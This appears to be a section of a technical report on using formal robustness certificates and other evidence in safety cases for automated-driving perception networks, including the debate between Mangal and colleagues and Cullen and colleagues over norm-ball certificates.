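*nn-dependability-kit* (Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg, 2018) presents an early safety argument that combines formal verification with other evidence. Its open-source toolkit supports a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way to draw safety arguments. The top goal is that a neural network functions correctly, and the goals beneath it cover data preparation, training, testing and operation. Formal verification is one of ten kinds of evidence in the diagram and supports a single goal within testing, assuming that engineers can state the required behaviour formally.

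The toolkit also measures how varied a dataset is, which could help an assessor judge a sample of certified frames. In one example, Cheng and colleagues describe road images by weather, time of day, lane, bend and road surface, which gives 72 possible combinations. Six images cover at most 8.3% of these, but they cover 32 of the 57 possible pairs of conditions, such as rain with a left bend. The toolkit then suggests collecting an image of a cloudy night on a dry right-hand bend in the inner lane. Covering every pair is a practical target, but the sample could still miss a dangerous combination of three conditions, and pair coverage doesn't show how often each combination occurs.

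Cheng and colleagues tested image robustness instead of proving it, applying seven kinds of change to images of German traffic signs. Gaussian noise reduced the network's confidence in one correct answer from 100% to 16.6%. Across the dataset, the network withstood haze and fog but needed improvement against snow and a simple adversarial attack. Developers can learn a lot from such results even without certificates.

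The table compares how different kinds of evidence help with four tasks.

| Evidence | Excluding a defined cause of failure | Finding counterexamples | Comparing versions | Catching regressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates | Yes, for the certified frames and set | Yes, with some verifiers | Difficult if one network is easier to verify | Thorough but slow |
| Corruption tests | No | Common weaknesses | Yes, on the same altered images | Fast enough to run on every build |
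| Adversarial search | No | The worst weaknesses it can find | Yes, if the attack suits both networks | Fast, by replaying old counterexamples |
| Field data | No | Causes that nobody anticipated | Only with a great deal of driving | After release |

How much a proof adds to a test depends on how many values can vary independently. For a single exposure factor between 0.8 and 1.25, a test at 200 evenly spaced values leaves only small gaps, so the proof adds little. For independent pixel noise, no test can cover a meaningful share of the possible images, so a proof would add much more, but proofs for detectors are also much harder to obtain for this kind of noise.

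The certified share can also rise when a new version of the detector is worse on some frames. Suppose the new version raises the number of certified frames from 812 to 830, but the verifier finds counterexamples for 40 frames that it had certified for the old version. In those 40 frames, exposure errors can now make the detector miss pedestrians that the old version provably detected. The developer should compare the versions frame by frame and keep every counterexample as a permanent test.

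Field data can reveal failures that no perturbation set covers, such as braking for a life-size photograph of a person on the back of a bus. Adding a new cause of failure to the safety case may then matter more than certifying the network against a known one on more frames.

### Published use by developers

Cheng and colleagues say that a proprietary version of the toolkit helped Audi assess a Level 3 component for motorway driving. In their verification example, a network selects which vehicle adaptive cruise control should follow. Its input is a list of up to ten boxes from a YOLO detector, plus lane information. If the detector finds only eight vehicles, the network must never select the empty ninth or tenth place. A verifier can check this for all inputs within stated limits because the inputs are a short list of meaningful numbers. Cheng and colleagues explain how to run the check but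 do not publish a result. Even a successful proof would not show that YOLO had found all the vehicles.

A search for published developer safety cases that cite local robustness certificates found none. Such citations may still exist, because the search didn't cover the full accounts of safety-case methods that Waymo and Aurora, two developers of automated vehicles, published in 2023. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) lists both accounts in its references. Developers may also keep such evidence confidential. The SMIRK safety case, which is fully public but comes from researchers, relies on tests.

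Academic proposals use certificates in safety arguments. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes an earlier framework that includes robustness verification as evidence, but criticises it for not fully explaining how such arguments fit into the safety case for the whole vehicle and for not relating them to ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or ISO/PAS 8800.

### The dispute over norm-ball certificates

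Mangal and colleagues argue that certifying robustness in norm balls is still worthwhile. They call it a minimum requirement for security-critical uses and give several other reasons.

- No later attack, however strong, can break a valid certificate within its budget.
- The methods carry over to changes such as rotation, if the engineer bounds the rotation angle instead of the pixel values.
- Adversarial examples show that a network relies on irrelevant features. Their analogy is a classifier that calls a cat a dog because there is a tennis ball in the picture.
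- Larger models and datasets have not removed the problem.

The argument about rotation is the most useful for driving, because verifiers developed for norm balls now certify robustness to changes in brightness, blur and camera angle.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security and may offer more "security theater" than protection. One reason is that a stable answer can be wrong. Their example is a classifier that returns the same class for every input, which would be certified everywhere but useless. They also point out that an attacker may not keep to the certified norm. When an image has many pixels, for instance, an L2 certificate covers all L-infinity perturbations only up to a very small size.

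Mangal and colleagues prove that an input that passes a certified check can't be an adversarial example. Cullen and colleagues state that a certificate provides no information about whether an attacker has altered the input. These claims about checks on live inputs seem to contradict each other because the two papers make different assumptions about the attacker.

Suppose inputs lie on a line, and a network outputs "pedestrian" below 0 and "no pedestrian" above 0. The check accepts any output that can't change within a distance of 1. A frame at −1 shows a pedestrian. An attacker who can move it by at most 1 can't get past 0, so the false output "no pedestrian" can't pass. An attacker who can move it by 3 can reach 2, where the false output passes. The proof by Mangal and colleagues covers only the weaker attacker. Cullen and colleagues accept that the output stays constant if the attacker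 can't move the input beyond the certified distance, but they don't think a deployed system can count on attackers being limited in that way.

Human labels resolve much of the objection for recorded frames, but a car has no labels for new scenes. Certificates are therefore more useful as evidence collected by a developer before release than for deciding which detections to trust while the car is driving.

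Cullen and colleagues also accept the reply that an incomplete improvement in security is still an improvement, but they expect the word "guarantee" to make users complacent, so that they neglect other defences. They support this with an analogy to privacy guarantees that serve mainly as advertising, but give no case in which a robustness certificate led a developer to drop a safeguard. The risk is plausible, and wording the claim precisely is an easy way to reduce it.

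Cullen and colleagues want only trusted people to see certificates, because they show an attacker where adversarial examples can't be, which narrows the search for one. A developer could therefore give the assessor the results for every frame and publish only the totals, the property and the perturbation set.

Mangal and colleagues themselves doubt the value of certifying a network after ordinary training, and favour training networks for a fast Lipschitz check. They cite a proof that if classes are far enough apart, some function always exists that classifies every input correctly, is robust and passes such a check. The proof doesn't show that training can find this function for a detector. Until training can, making norm-ball robustness a minimum requirement for release would rule out the full-size detectors that cars need.
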